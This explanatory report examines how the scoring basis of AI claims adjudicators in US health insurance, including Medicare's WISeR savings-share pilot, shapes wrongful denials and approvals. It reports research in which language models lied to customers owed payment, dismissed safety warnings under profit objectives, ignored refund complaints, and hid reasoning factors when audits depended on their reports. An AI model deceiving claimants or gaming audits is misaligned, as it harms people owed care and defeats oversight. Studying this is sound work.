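# Which stakeholder's satisfaction should score an AI claims adjudicator

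## What an AI claims adjudicator does and how a score shapes it

An AI claims adjudicator is software that decides claims for payment or benefits, or recommends decisions on them. The payer is the insurer or public programme that pays successful claims. Tax authorities and social media companies run similar systems, but much of the public evidence comes from health insurance in the United States. American payers use the software for utilization review, which checks whether a medical service meets their coverage rules. Prior authorization is utilization review done before the patient gets the service.

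Payers say they need the check because doctors order a good deal of care that does little good. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to Congress from MACPAC, its advisory commission on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), cites estimates of wasteful spending in American health care that range from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year. Doctors and patients say the check delays or blocks care that people need. Software makes each check cheaper and applies one way of deciding to every request, so how its owners judge its performance matters a lot. Its scoring basis is the quantity they use to judge it. They may also use that quantity to train or tune the software, or to set what they pay its supplier.

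### How many insurers use AI for review

State insurance regulators surveyed 93 large health insurers in 16 states, and 84 percent said they used AI for some purpose. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, report from the same survey that 37 percent used it for prior authorization, 44 percent for adjudicating claims and 56 percent for utilization management, which covers everything payers do to limit unneeded care. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) gives a figure of 68 percent for prior authorization approvals, but it covers only sellers of individual major medical plans and includes companies still exploring the idea.

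The regulators' own memo, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), counts 52 companies with AI for approving requests in their individual plans and nine with AI for denying them, apparently on the same generous basis. All these numbers are probably out of date. InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* reports that Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, acknowledged this when presenting them.

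The gap between 52 and nine fits what Medicaid agencies and insurers told MACPAC in interviews in 2025. Those who used automation to decide requests said that their tools either approve a request or refer it to a clinician, and that only people deny care on medical grounds. One state's system automatically denies requests for administrative reasons, such as an incomplete form, and tells the doctor's office to resubmit. So the software mostly influences denials by choosing which requests go to someone who might deny them. It is unknown whether this raises or lowers the number of denials, because MACPAC notes that no study has compared denial rates, or wrongful denial rates, with and without automation.

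### One request, from order to outside review

In 2024 the news organisation ProPublica, working with the Capitol Forum, reconstructed the case of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio man who became short of breath in the fall of 2021. An ultrasound showed that his heart was pumping poorly. His doctor wanted to insert a catheter to look for blocked arteries, a procedure that costs about $3,500.

Before a payer decides anything, the doctor's office has to assemble the records and make the case, unpaid. In one case study that MACPAC cites, drafting a request letter for orthopedic surgery took one to two hours by hand and ten minutes with generative AI. Some doctors stop making requests. ProPublica found that requests for cardiology scans in Vermont's Medicaid programme fell by 38 percent in a little more than a year under an outside reviewer. The reviewer said that doctors make fewer inappropriate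 requests when they know someone is watching, while doctors said that fighting the reviewer had worn them out. Either way, the payer saves money on the requests that doctors don't make, without recording a denial.

Cupp's insurer, UnitedHealthcare, had handed the decision to EviCore, a company that reviews requests for insurers covering about 100 million people. EviCore's software scores each request from data that the doctor's office enters and can approve it immediately. An instant approval saves the patient a wait and the payer a reviewer's time, but the payer must then pay for the service. Requests that the software does not approve go to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can deny them. The payer may also ask for more documents or approve part of a request. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the example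 of approving ten of 14 therapy sessions. EviCore denied Cupp's request in full, calling the catheter "not medically necessary."

Cupp's doctor prescribed medication and asked for the catheter procedure again, and EviCore refused again. The doctor then ordered a nuclear stress test, which costs about $315, and EviCore approved it, reducing the payer's bill by about $3,200. Cupp had the test almost three months after the first refusal and died of cardiac arrest the following night. ProPublica consulted four cardiology experts; three thought the catheter procedure was appropriate, and one would have started with the stress test.

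This delay need not appear in a payer's response times, because the months pass between answers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the median response time for a standard request at about one day, well within the 14 or 15 days that federal rules allowed in 2025.

Cupp's doctor gave up after the second refusal. The next step would have been an appeal, a request for the payer to reconsider. If nobody appeals, the payer keeps the saving. If the patient wins, the payer pays what it would have paid anyway, plus the cost of handling the appeal, and the patient gets the care late.

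The next step after a failed appeal depends on the type of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public Medicare programme for older Americans, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, according to KFF. Patients in Medicaid managed care or Affordable Care Act Marketplace plans get no automatic outside review. A dispute can also go before a judge, but that is slow. Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news site STAT, described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm had predicted she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

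### Two errors and four ways to score them

An adjudicator can make a wrongful denial, which refuses a claim that meets the coverage rules, or a wrongful approval, which pays a claim that does not. Federal inspectors found in 2022 that 13 percent of the denied requests they examined met Medicare's coverage rules, according to a guide from the research association AcademyHealth (2026).

Both definitions refer to the coverage rules, which can differ from good medicine. EviCore judged Cupp's catheter by its own guidelines, which several medical societies have complained about. Missing paperwork also makes the definitions harder to apply. EviCore says its most common reason for a denial is that the doctor left out necessary information. In such a case, the patient may well qualify for the service even though the request doesn't show it.

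The four main scoring bases treat the two errors very differently.

- **Money saved for the payer** goes up with every denial, wrongful or not, and down with every wrongful approval. It also goes down with every correct approval. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a model that the insurer CVS tested to "Maximize Approvals". The company worried about lost profit, and its documents labelled the approvals it thought should have been denials "Mistake" approvals.
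- **Clinicians' satisfaction** falls with refusals and paperwork. A doctor whose doubtful request goes through has no reason to complain.
- **Patients' health** registers a wrongful denial if the patient gets worse for lack of treatment, and a wrongful approval only if the needless treatment does harm. Wasted money does not enter into it.
- **The overturn rate**, the share of appealed denials that the payer or an outside reviewer reverses, covers only the denials that somebody contests. Approvals of either kind are absent.

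### How a score becomes behaviour

A measure tends to become less reliable when people use it as a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the insurer Humana reworded its denial templates to better "uphold a denial on appeal". Such a change can lower the overturn rate without making any denial more correct.

One way a score can shape an adjudicator is through its **training labels**, the answers that a model learns to reproduce. Insurance tools commonly learn from past claims, as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* describes, and the practice extends beyond health. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) tuned a language model on millions of old warranty claims so that its recommendations would resemble what the business had done before. The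 score is then resemblance to past practice, whatever that practice was meant to achieve. Mello and colleagues warn that a tool trained this way treats an insurer's old denials as true signals that the care was inappropriate. The choice of what to predict also matters. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored predicting which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. A payer could use those predictions either to withdraw its weakest denials or to find the patients who won't appeal.

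**Reinforcement learning** would be the most direct route. The software receives a number for each outcome, and training shifts it towards whatever earns higher numbers. Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026), in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, built a research version at Stanford with invented requests and real Medicare policy text. Their agent pulls up passages of policy one at a time, 20 at most, and then stops. A rule-based checker decides the request (approve, deny or hold) from those passages alone. The agent earns +1 if the decision matches the one that the full policy text supports and −1 if it does not, and each passage costs a small amount λ. After n passages the total is

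G = ±1 − λn

One version of the agent reached the right decision in 92 percent of test requests by reading all 20 passages every time, compared with 62 percent for the best fixed reading rule. When the researchers raised λ to 0.2, it began to read selectively. This may be because, with that penalty, a correct decision after 20 passages scores 1 − 4 = −3, while a wrong decision with no reading scores −1. Anyone who sets λ at 0.2 has, perhaps unintentionally, ranked a wrong decision made without reading above a correct one made after reading all 20 passages.

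The system in that experiment was rewarded for correctness, and no payer has deployed it. There is no evidence that any insurer trains a working adjudicator by directly rewarding it for savings or any other score. MACPAC's interviewees mostly described rules-based algorithms, but that is weak reassurance because patients' advocates told MACPAC that payers often cite intellectual property to keep outsiders from examining their tools.

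The threshold for sending a request to human review is much better documented. Former EviCore employees told ProPublica about what some insiders called "the dial". The software estimates each request's chance of approval, and the company chooses the score below which a person must review it. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 requests score between 75 and 95 percent, with an average of 85. With the threshold at 75, the software approves all 300. With the threshold at 95, all 300 go to reviewers, who will refuse about 45 of them if the scores are accurate. Cigna, which owns EviCore, replied that the company uses algorithms only to speed up approvals. Even if that is true, raising the threshold can lead to more denials by reviewers, although the model is unchanged and the software itself denies nothing. The Medicaid systems that MACPAC studied in 2025 used this approve-or-refer design. The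 evidence that companies move the threshold to reach a savings figure is testimony from former staff, published in 2024.

**Targets for human reviewers** affect the people who receive those referrals. Gail Miller, a doctor who joined EviCore in 2018, told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. A reviewer on that schedule will rely on whatever summary the software supplies. In 2026, Mello and colleagues reported concerns that such summaries bias reviewers toward a particular answer and that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations, but they gave no measurements of how often this happens. These concerns suggest that a legal requirement for a human to sign each denial protects patients only to the extent that the reviewer has time to disagree.

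The final route is the **contract** with the company that supplies the review. EviCore sells some of its work at a flat rate. Under what it calls risk contracts, it takes on the cost of claims. If an insurer spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the bill below that, EviCore keeps the difference or splits it with the insurer. Such a contract doesn't change the software directly, but it gives the supplier a reason to adjust the software to lower spending. In 2026, the federal government is using a version of this arrangement in WISeR, a Medicare pilot that pays companies a percentage of the spending they cut (Bair, 2026, *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*).

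### Why half the errors stay out of sight

Suppose an adjudicator wrongly approves a scan. The patient gets the scan and the doctor gets the fee, so neither has any reason to complain. Nobody learns of the mistake unless the payer reviews the claim. A wrongful denial is easier to discover because the patient might appeal.

This is a case of selective labels, where the correct answer becomes known only for some cases and the decision itself helps determine which. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant, and released defendants are not a random sample of everyone who came before the court.

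Appeals leave an even larger gap in insurance. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, denied 7.7 percent of the requests in full or in part, and received appeals against 11.5 percent of the denials. Appeals therefore tested fewer than one decision in a hundred, and only denials that someone had the energy to contest.

The gap undermines both training and evaluation. In the historical data, a wrongful approval looks the same as a correct one, and a wrongful denial that nobody contested looks the same as a correct denial. Of the 84 insurers that answered Humphreys's question, 69 said they document the accuracy of their models' outcomes. But a model can agree with past decisions 99 percent of the time and still repeat their errors. Statisticians have made some progress on this problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of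 AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes new methods for estimating performance from data that the old decision system generated.

The scoring basis affects which errors stay hidden. Approvals go untested when a payer scores the adjudicator by appeals. Scoring by patients' health makes refusals hard to check instead, because the payer can follow the people who got the treatment but cannot observe how the people it refused would have done with it.

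## One set of claims under five scores: a worked example

Suppose an AI adjudicator receives 200 claims for $1,000 each and can only approve or deny them. The number it should deny depends on how it is scored, even with the same information about the claims. A small model can show this by separating the probability of an outcome from the value somebody puts on it, an old idea from medical decision analysis. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to medical AI, where the patient, the doctor and the payer may value the same outcome differently.

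The adjudicator knows four numbers about each claim:

- c, the cost of paying it
- p, the probability that it meets the coverage rules
- a, the probability that someone appeals if the adjudicator denies it
- r, the probability that an appeal succeeds

A successful appeal makes the payer pay the full cost, so a denial ends in payment with probability ar.

Half of the 200 claims come from people who appeal 30 percent of their denials, and half from people who appeal 5 percent. Each group has 80 strong claims (p = 0.95) and 20 weak ones (p = 0.2), so about 80 of its 100 claims meet the rules. Appeals succeed 80 percent of the time (r = 0.8) for both strong and weak claims. That rate is realistic as an average because Medicare Advantage plans overturned 81 percent of appealed denials in 2024, according to Undark (2026).

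### The best policy under each score

**Savings.** An approval costs the payer c. A denial costs it c only if an appeal succeeds, which comes to arc on average. The expected saving from a denial is therefore

c − arc = c(1 − ar)

This is positive whenever ar is below 1, so the adjudicator denies all 200 claims, including about 160 that meet the rules. Each denial saves $760 on average in the group that appeals more and $960 in the other. The formula doesn't contain p. Appeals also cost money to handle, but in the group that appeals more, denial stays profitable unless each appeal on a $1,000 claim costs the payer more than about $2,500 to process.

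**Clinicians' satisfaction.** If every denial annoys the doctor and no approval does, approval scores better on every claim, whatever the four numbers are. The adjudicator therefore approves all 200 claims, including about 40 that don't meet the rules.

**Patients' health.** This score needs a fifth number, b, the expected health benefit of the service in dollars. Scored on health alone, the adjudicator would approve any claim with b above zero. But a payer with a limited budget could spend the same money on someone else's care, so under a more practical version of the score, the adjudicator would approve a claim when b is greater than c. Again p doesn't affect the decision, because whether a service meets the rules doesn't determine how much it helps the patient.

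Under this score, the adjudicator separates strong claims from weak ones only if the coverage rules track benefit to the patient. Suppose a service that meets the rules is worth B to the patient and any other service is worth nothing. If p is the probability that a service meets the rules, its expected benefit b is pB, and the adjudicator approves when p is above c/B. If c is $1,000 and B is $2,000, that threshold is 0.5, so the adjudicator approves the strong claims and denies the weak ones.

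**Fewest overturned denials.** Each denial adds ar to the expected number of overturned denials and an approval adds nothing, so the safest policy is to approve everything. Denying people who will never appeal, or never win, doesn't affect the score, so even slight pressure to save money would lead the adjudicator to deny them. Everyone in this example sometimes appeals, so the adjudicator approves all 200 claims.

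A payer that reports the overturn rate, instead of the number of overturned denials, can also lower its figure by denying more claims that patients will lose on appeal. If patients appeal 100 denials and win 80, the rate is 80 percent. If the payer then denies another 100 claims and patients lose all of those appeals, the rate falls to 40 percent, although the payer has corrected nothing.

**Random re-review.** Here a second reviewer decides a random sample of cases again, both approved and denied. Let w be how many times worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful approval. The expected penalty for denying is pw, and the expected penalty for approving is 1 − p. The adjudicator should therefore deny when

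p < 1/(1 + w)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful denial is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.25. Either way, the adjudicator denies the 40 weak claims and approves the 160 strong ones, which produces about eight wrongful denials and eight wrongful approvals. This score is the only one of the five under which p always matters.

The threshold depends on the sample's composition, not its size. If the reviewer checks denials k times as often as approvals, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + kw). Appeals are the extreme case, because nobody appeals an approval. As k grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero and the adjudicator approves everything.

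Language models respond to a similar difference in audit rules, at least when the payoffs are explicit. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a menu of reports about the factors behind an answer. They overwhelmingly chose to leave factors out when the chance of an audit depended on what they reported, and overwhelmingly chose the truthful report when it didn't. Models that saw only a description of the audit policy, without the payoffs, picked the truthful report much less often. So a payer can't assume that a language model will work out the best response to an audit rule by itself.

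### Savings with a penalty for overturned denials

An obvious repair is to keep savings as the score but charge the payer a penalty, F, for each denial that an appeal overturns. A denial is then worth

c(1 − ar) − arF = c − ar(c + F)

and the adjudicator denies when ar is below c/(c + F). With a penalty of four times the cost of the claim, the cut-off is 0.20.

In the group that appeals 30 percent of denials, ar is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Denying one of these claims loses the payer $200 on average, so the adjudicator approves them all. In the group that appeals 5 percent, ar is 0.04 and denying a claim gains the payer $800 on average, so the adjudicator denies all 100 claims, although they are as good as those in the first group.

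About 80 of those 100 denials are wrongful. The payer can expect five appeals and four reversals, which cost it $4,000 in claims and $16,000 in penalties. It keeps the other $80,000. Someone who looked only at overturned denials would see four among 200 claims and might conclude that the adjudicator was doing well.

The table compares the policies. It counts errors at the first decision, before any appeals. The health row assumes that a service is worth $2,000 if it meets the rules and nothing if it doesn't.

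| Score | Deny when | Claims denied | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | ar < 1 | 200 | 160 | 0 |
| Clinicians' satisfaction | never | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Patients' health | b < c | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Fewest overturned denials | never, unless ar = 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Random re-review, errors equally bad | p < 0.5 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Savings with a penalty of 4c | ar < 0.20 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

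So far, weak claims have won appeals as often as strong ones, which may be unrealistic. Suppose instead that appeals are accurate, so that r equals p. In the group that appeals 30 percent of denials, ar is now 0.285 for a strong claim and 0.06 for a weak one, so the adjudicator correctly approves the strong claims and denies the weak ones. In the other group, ar is only 0.0475 even for a strong claim, so the adjudicator still denies everything. More accurate appeals therefore mostly help the people who use them. At this cut-off, the adjudicator denies anyone who appeals less than 20 percent of the time, even if their appeal would be certain to succeed.

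A larger penalty would also protect the group that appeals 5 percent of denials, but with r back at 0.8, F would have to be at least 24 times the cost of the claim, or $24,000 for each overturned $1,000 denial.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that act as patient advocates, cites evidence that patients in households with incomes under $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial. An adjudicator tuned to savings and penalties could therefore treat poorer patients worse without anyone intending it. This could happen even without income data if something else in the claim, such as an address, roughly indicated income.

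### If the adjudicator cannot predict who appeals

Suppose the software cannot tell the two groups apart. It must then use the average appeal probability of 17.5 percent, which makes ar equal to 0.14 for every claim. This is below the cut-off of 0.20, so the software denies all 200 claims. The two groups now get equal treatment, but the group that appeals more is worse off than before and the other group gains nothing.

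With a penalty above about 6.1 times the cost of the claim, the same software would approve all 200 claims. Software that can tell the groups apart would keep denying the second group until the penalty reached 24 times the cost. Removing the ability to predict appeals therefore works only if the penalty is also large enough for the average claimant.

Such predictions are realistic, and UnitedHealthcare has explored making them. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) provides data and benchmarks for models that predict how appeals turn out. It suggests that regulators could use good predictors for oversight and that patients could use them to decide whether to appeal. It also warns that a mistaken prediction could convince a patient that an appeal is hopeless. In the model, that would lower a and make each denial more profitable.

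### Assumptions that matter

The model holds the set of claims fixed, but doctors respond to how payers decide. An adjudicator that approved everything would probably attract more doubtful requests, so the 40 wrongful approvals in the table are likely an underestimate. One that denied everything would discourage doctors from asking, as happened with Vermont's cardiology scans. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) describes Medi-Sim, a simulation that treats providers' best response to a payment rule as part of the environment.

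It also assumes that the adjudicator knows p, but p depends on what the doctor's office sends. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) describes a patient with chest discomfort whose doctor requests a scan of the blood vessels to exclude serious causes. With the full list of possible diagnoses and their probabilities, the risk comes to 5.57 percent, and the insurer's rule approves the scan. But a request normally carries diagnosis codes, and no code can express a risk of 5.57 percent. Suppose the insurer's system receives probabilities only for the coded diagnoses, acid reflux and muscle pain, which together account for 70 percent of the probability. The dangerous diagnoses fall within the remaining 30 percent. The insurer's rule can then deny the scan, even though the patient and the underlying model are the same.

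Random re-review looks good in the table partly because the second reviewer is assumed never to make a mistake. But when two pairs of claims experts reviewed a sample from *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark of 3,780 generated insurance claims, the members of each pair agreed about 91 percent of the time. Suppose the second reviewer misjudges a tenth of valid claims and a tenth of invalid ones. The reviewer then judges a claim valid with probability 0.8p + 0.1. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold on p stays at 0.5. If a wrongful denial is four times as bad as a wrongful approval, the threshold drops from 0.2 to 0.125, so the adjudicator approves some claims that it ought to deny.

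Two simplifications make appeals look better than they are. The model counts a denial reversed on appeal as fully repaired, although the patient may have waited months for care, and it leaves out the hours that patients and doctors spend on the appeal. It also omits partial approvals and the human reviewers who make most real denials. Each policy in the table represents a whole review process tuned to one score, regardless of which parts are software.

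### Language models given different objectives

The biggest assumption in this example is that an adjudicator does whatever maximises its score. Giving language models the same claims under different stated objectives and counting the denials would test this directly, but no such experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist.

Existing tests of claims work mostly hold the objective fixed. The six models in *InsClaimBench* faced one correct answer per claim and decided correctly whether to pay in 74 to 80 percent of cases. On medical claims the range was 65 to 74 percent, while the human experts averaged about 97 percent on their sample of all claim types. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), agents carry out a payer's utilization review against set criteria, and in some tasks they must defend or revise a preliminary denial in a live exchange with a simulated physician. According to *Governed Reasoning for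 Institutional AI* (2026), the known failures of simple systems that review prior authorization appeals include a tendency to approve regardless of the criteria and giving way when the treating doctor calls a case urgent. If that is right, a language model without a stated objective may already lean towards the policy that satisfies clinicians.

An older demonstration comes close to the missing experiment, but it covers only one patient. Yu and colleagues described a 14-year-old boy, short for his age but with no known medical cause, and asked GPT-4 about growth hormone treatment from the perspectives of the treating doctor, the insurance company and the boy's parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended treatment as the doctor and offered a scientific rationale for refusing it as the insurer. The case was deliberately controversial,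 so it can't show how a change of role would affect a clear claim.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides the best recent evidence. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, put 18 models in customer service jobs in eight fields, including health insurance claims. Each model first had to show, in a neutral test, that it knew what the customer was entitled to. It then dealt with a simulated customer after privately receiving either instructions to follow the policy accurately, a business reason to avoid paying, or instructions to refuse and make up an explanation.

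When customers were owed something, the models made false claims in about a quarter of conversations under the business objective and in about 69 percent under the order to deceive. Under the neutral note, no model's reported rate exceeded 2.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied under any of the notes, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations under the business objective alone.

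These results support the idea that a stated objective can change how a model handles a valid claim, but they don't measure denials, because a model can refuse a claim without lying, or lie and still pay it. The business objective was also quite blunt. For store refunds, it was to avoid paying "by any means available to you in the conversation", which is close to an instruction to deny.

Another result resembles the two-group example in that people who don't check can lose more even when the software treats everyone alike. The models lied to trusting and suspicious customers about equally often, so there is no sign that they singled out easy targets. But among the 11 models that lied most, trusting customers caught only 32 percent of the lies told under the business objective, while suspicious customers caught 72 percent.

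The same researchers also fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on conversations that ended the way the company preferred. Its rate of lying under the business objective rose only from 51 to 52 percent. Fine-tuning on conversations in which the customer got what they were owed lowered the rate to 40 percent. The first result is weak evidence that training on a payer's savings would be harmless, because only a tenth of the model's original attempts had ended the company's way, which left few examples to train on.

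Vending-Bench 2 simulates a vending machine business whose customers sometimes demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent's score is its bank balance after a year. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive run while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. The savings formula predicts this behaviour when customers have no effective appeal, but without a run under another objective, nobody can tell how much of it came from the score.

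Changing the objective does not always change who loses. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models played experts selling treatments under four objectives. The models told to value efficiency charged the least, but in one version of the market consumers could expect to lose money under all four.

Some evidence also suggests that an objective can change how a model reads the facts. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) ran 3,600 trials in which eight models released in 2025 assessed company documents containing an ambiguous warning about safety or compliance. Adding an instruction to maximise profit made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the warning, and how often they recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent. They also rated the same risk as less severe, although three of the eight hardly changed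 their judgments. In a follow-up on four models, an objective focused on safety had almost no effect.

None of these documents was an insurance claim, and every model flagged obvious dangers. But many contested claims are ambiguous too. The worked example assumes that p stays the same whichever score the payer chooses. If a savings objective also lowers the model's estimate of p, the payer can't fix the problem just by moving the threshold.

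## Paying reviewers a share of the savings: Medicare's WISeR pilot

Since January 2026, the US government has paid private companies by a published formula that resembles the savings score in the worked example. The companies review treatment requests under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, a pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue the pilot until the end of 2031. It applies to Original Medicare, in which the government itself pays doctors for each service. The treatments under review include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

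Before WISeR, Original Medicare rarely made doctors get permission in advance. Its ordinary contractors check a small share of claims before payment, and CMS pays them for what those checks cost, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026), a legal decision from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Those contractors earn nothing extra for denying a claim, whereas CMS pays a WISeR company a share of the spending that its denials are supposed to have prevented.

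As a reason for the pilot, CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that Original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Paying reviewers a share of the savings gives them a reason to look for the excess services that doctors have a reason to provide when they earn a fee for each one. CMS tried to limit the harm from delay by choosing mostly elective services that are not the first treatment a patient would try.

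### From request to appeal

In each state, one company, or vendor, does the reviewing. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives doctors two options. They can ask for approval first, and the vendor should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting would endanger the patient. Or they can provide the service without asking. Medicare then holds the claim while the vendor requests the medical records and decides whether Medicare should pay.

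A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it any number of times and can ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's clinicians, but the same vendor decides the resubmission. To reach a formal appeal heard by someone else, the doctor has to provide the service, bill for it, wait for Medicare to deny the claim and then contest that denial. Few doctors will want to implant an expensive device on the chance of winning payment later. Appealing is easier in Medicare Advantage, where patients can do it before treatment, yet they still contest only about one denial in nine.

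### The payment formula

For each denial that stands, the vendor earns

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The **regional benchmark** is the average amount Medicare recently paid in the area when a patient had the service, including most other things billed for the same day. It excludes the patient's share of the bill. For a claim that arrives after treatment, CMS instead uses the amount Medicare would have paid for the denied services.

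The **discount** accounts for denials that would have happened without the pilot. If Medicare's ordinary contractors refused 3 percent of claims for a service in 2025 because the patient didn't need it, CMS takes 3 percent off the benchmark.

The **quality multiplier** is 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the percentage of available points the vendor earns on CMS's quality measures.

The 25 percent rate comes from the guide. Some press reports give 10 to 20 percent, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said "as much as 20 percent" when describing its lawsuit against CMS for records about the pilot. These lower figures may reflect older terms, since CMS revised the payment method in December 2025.

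For a service with a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 3 percent, a reviewer with full marks for quality earns $2,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = $485 for a denial that stands. A reviewer in the worst quality band earns $436.50.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Pay per standing denial | Denials needed to earn $485,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $485.00 | 1,000 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $460.75 | 1,053 |
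| Below 60% | 90% | $436.50 | 1,112 |

A vendor in the lowest band can therefore recover its loss with about 11 percent more denials. A vendor that had been denying 20 percent of requests would need to deny just over 22 percent. Below a score of 60, further mistakes don't reduce the multiplier, so a vendor scoring 5 earns the same per denial as one scoring 59.

### What the formula rewards

An approval earns the vendor nothing. Let f be the payment for a standing denial, s the probability that a resubmission or appeal reverses it, and h the extra cost of handling a denial instead of an approval, such as a clinician's time and any resubmissions. Denying is then more profitable than approving when

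f(1 − s) > h

If f is $485 and half of all denials are later reversed, the vendor gains from denying unless each denial adds more than $242.50 to its costs. Like the savings score in the worked example, the formula doesn't include the probability that the request meets the coverage rules. That probability matters only indirectly, because a doctor with a strong case is more likely to get a denial reversed. If the doctor has a 90 percent chance of reversing it, the denial is worth $48.50 to the vendor on average, but it is worth the full $485 if the doctor gives up, however strong the case was.

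The payment also rises in proportion to the price of the service. With the same discount, denying a $20,000 implant earns the reviewer $4,850. A clinician's review of the implant probably doesn't cost ten times as much as a review of an injection, so the incentive to deny is strongest for expensive services.

The formula doesn't subtract the cost of whatever the patient gets instead. A patient who is refused an injection may end up with surgery or long-term painkillers, which Medicare would also pay for. EviCore's risk contracts reward any fall in spending, including one caused by discouraged doctors making fewer requests. A WISeR vendor earns money only from requests it denies, so it has a financial reason to keep requests coming and to refuse more of them.

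Little is public about how the vendors' AI works or what data they trained it on, so it is unclear whether the formula has influenced the software itself.

### Testing the safeguards against the formula

CMS argues that several features of the pilot discourage inappropriate denials. The first one listed in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* is that a licensed clinician must review every denial. According to *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, by the law firm Crowell, CMS says clinicians make all decisions not to pay. The review requirement raises h in the formula. If a reviewer costs $200 an hour and spends half an hour on a case, the review adds $100 to the cost of a denial that could pay $485, so denial is less attractive but still profitable. A four-minute review of the kind EviCore's staff described would add about $13. The clinicians also work for the vendor, and the participant guide sets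 no minimum time for a review.

A stronger protection is that CMS pays nothing for a denial that is reversed by a resubmission or a successful appeal. If an appeal succeeds after CMS has paid, CMS takes the money back. But the vendor then earns the same as if it had approved the request at the start, which is nothing, and loses only its handling costs. WISeR adds no penalty for a wrong denial, whereas in the worked example, changing the adjudicator's behaviour took a penalty of several times the price of the claim.

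Resubmissions are a weaker check than they seem because the vendor decides the result, and it loses its $485 if it reverses its own denial. A doctor can resubmit repeatedly, and each round costs the vendor money, but it also takes up time at the doctor's office that Medicare doesn't pay for.

CMS also says that a vendor receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits. According to CMS, this encourages accuracy on the first review, since the vendor has to pay for processing the extra requests. The rule removes the most obvious abuse, collecting $485 for each of five refusals. But under CMS's participant guide, a request from the same doctor more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new, and a second denial can earn a second payment. A request from a different doctor also counts as new.

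Under the guide's criteria, an approved resubmission cancels the vendor's payment only if the doctor sent it within 120 days. Suppose a doctor gives up after a denial in January, the patient's pain gets worse, and the doctor asks again in June and is approved. The vendor can keep its fee for the January denial, even though Medicare still paid for the treatment a few months later.

Vendors can also earn money by denying requests over paperwork, even though CMS describes the payments as a reward for catching care that fails Medicare's coverage rules. The guide lets vendors refuse a request that contains technical errors or too little information. They can't profit from refusing one that lacks a patient number or a named service, because CMS needs those details to calculate the payment. But if a request has the basic details and lacks, say, a record of earlier treatment, refusing it can earn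 the vendor full payment unless the doctor fixes the problem in time.

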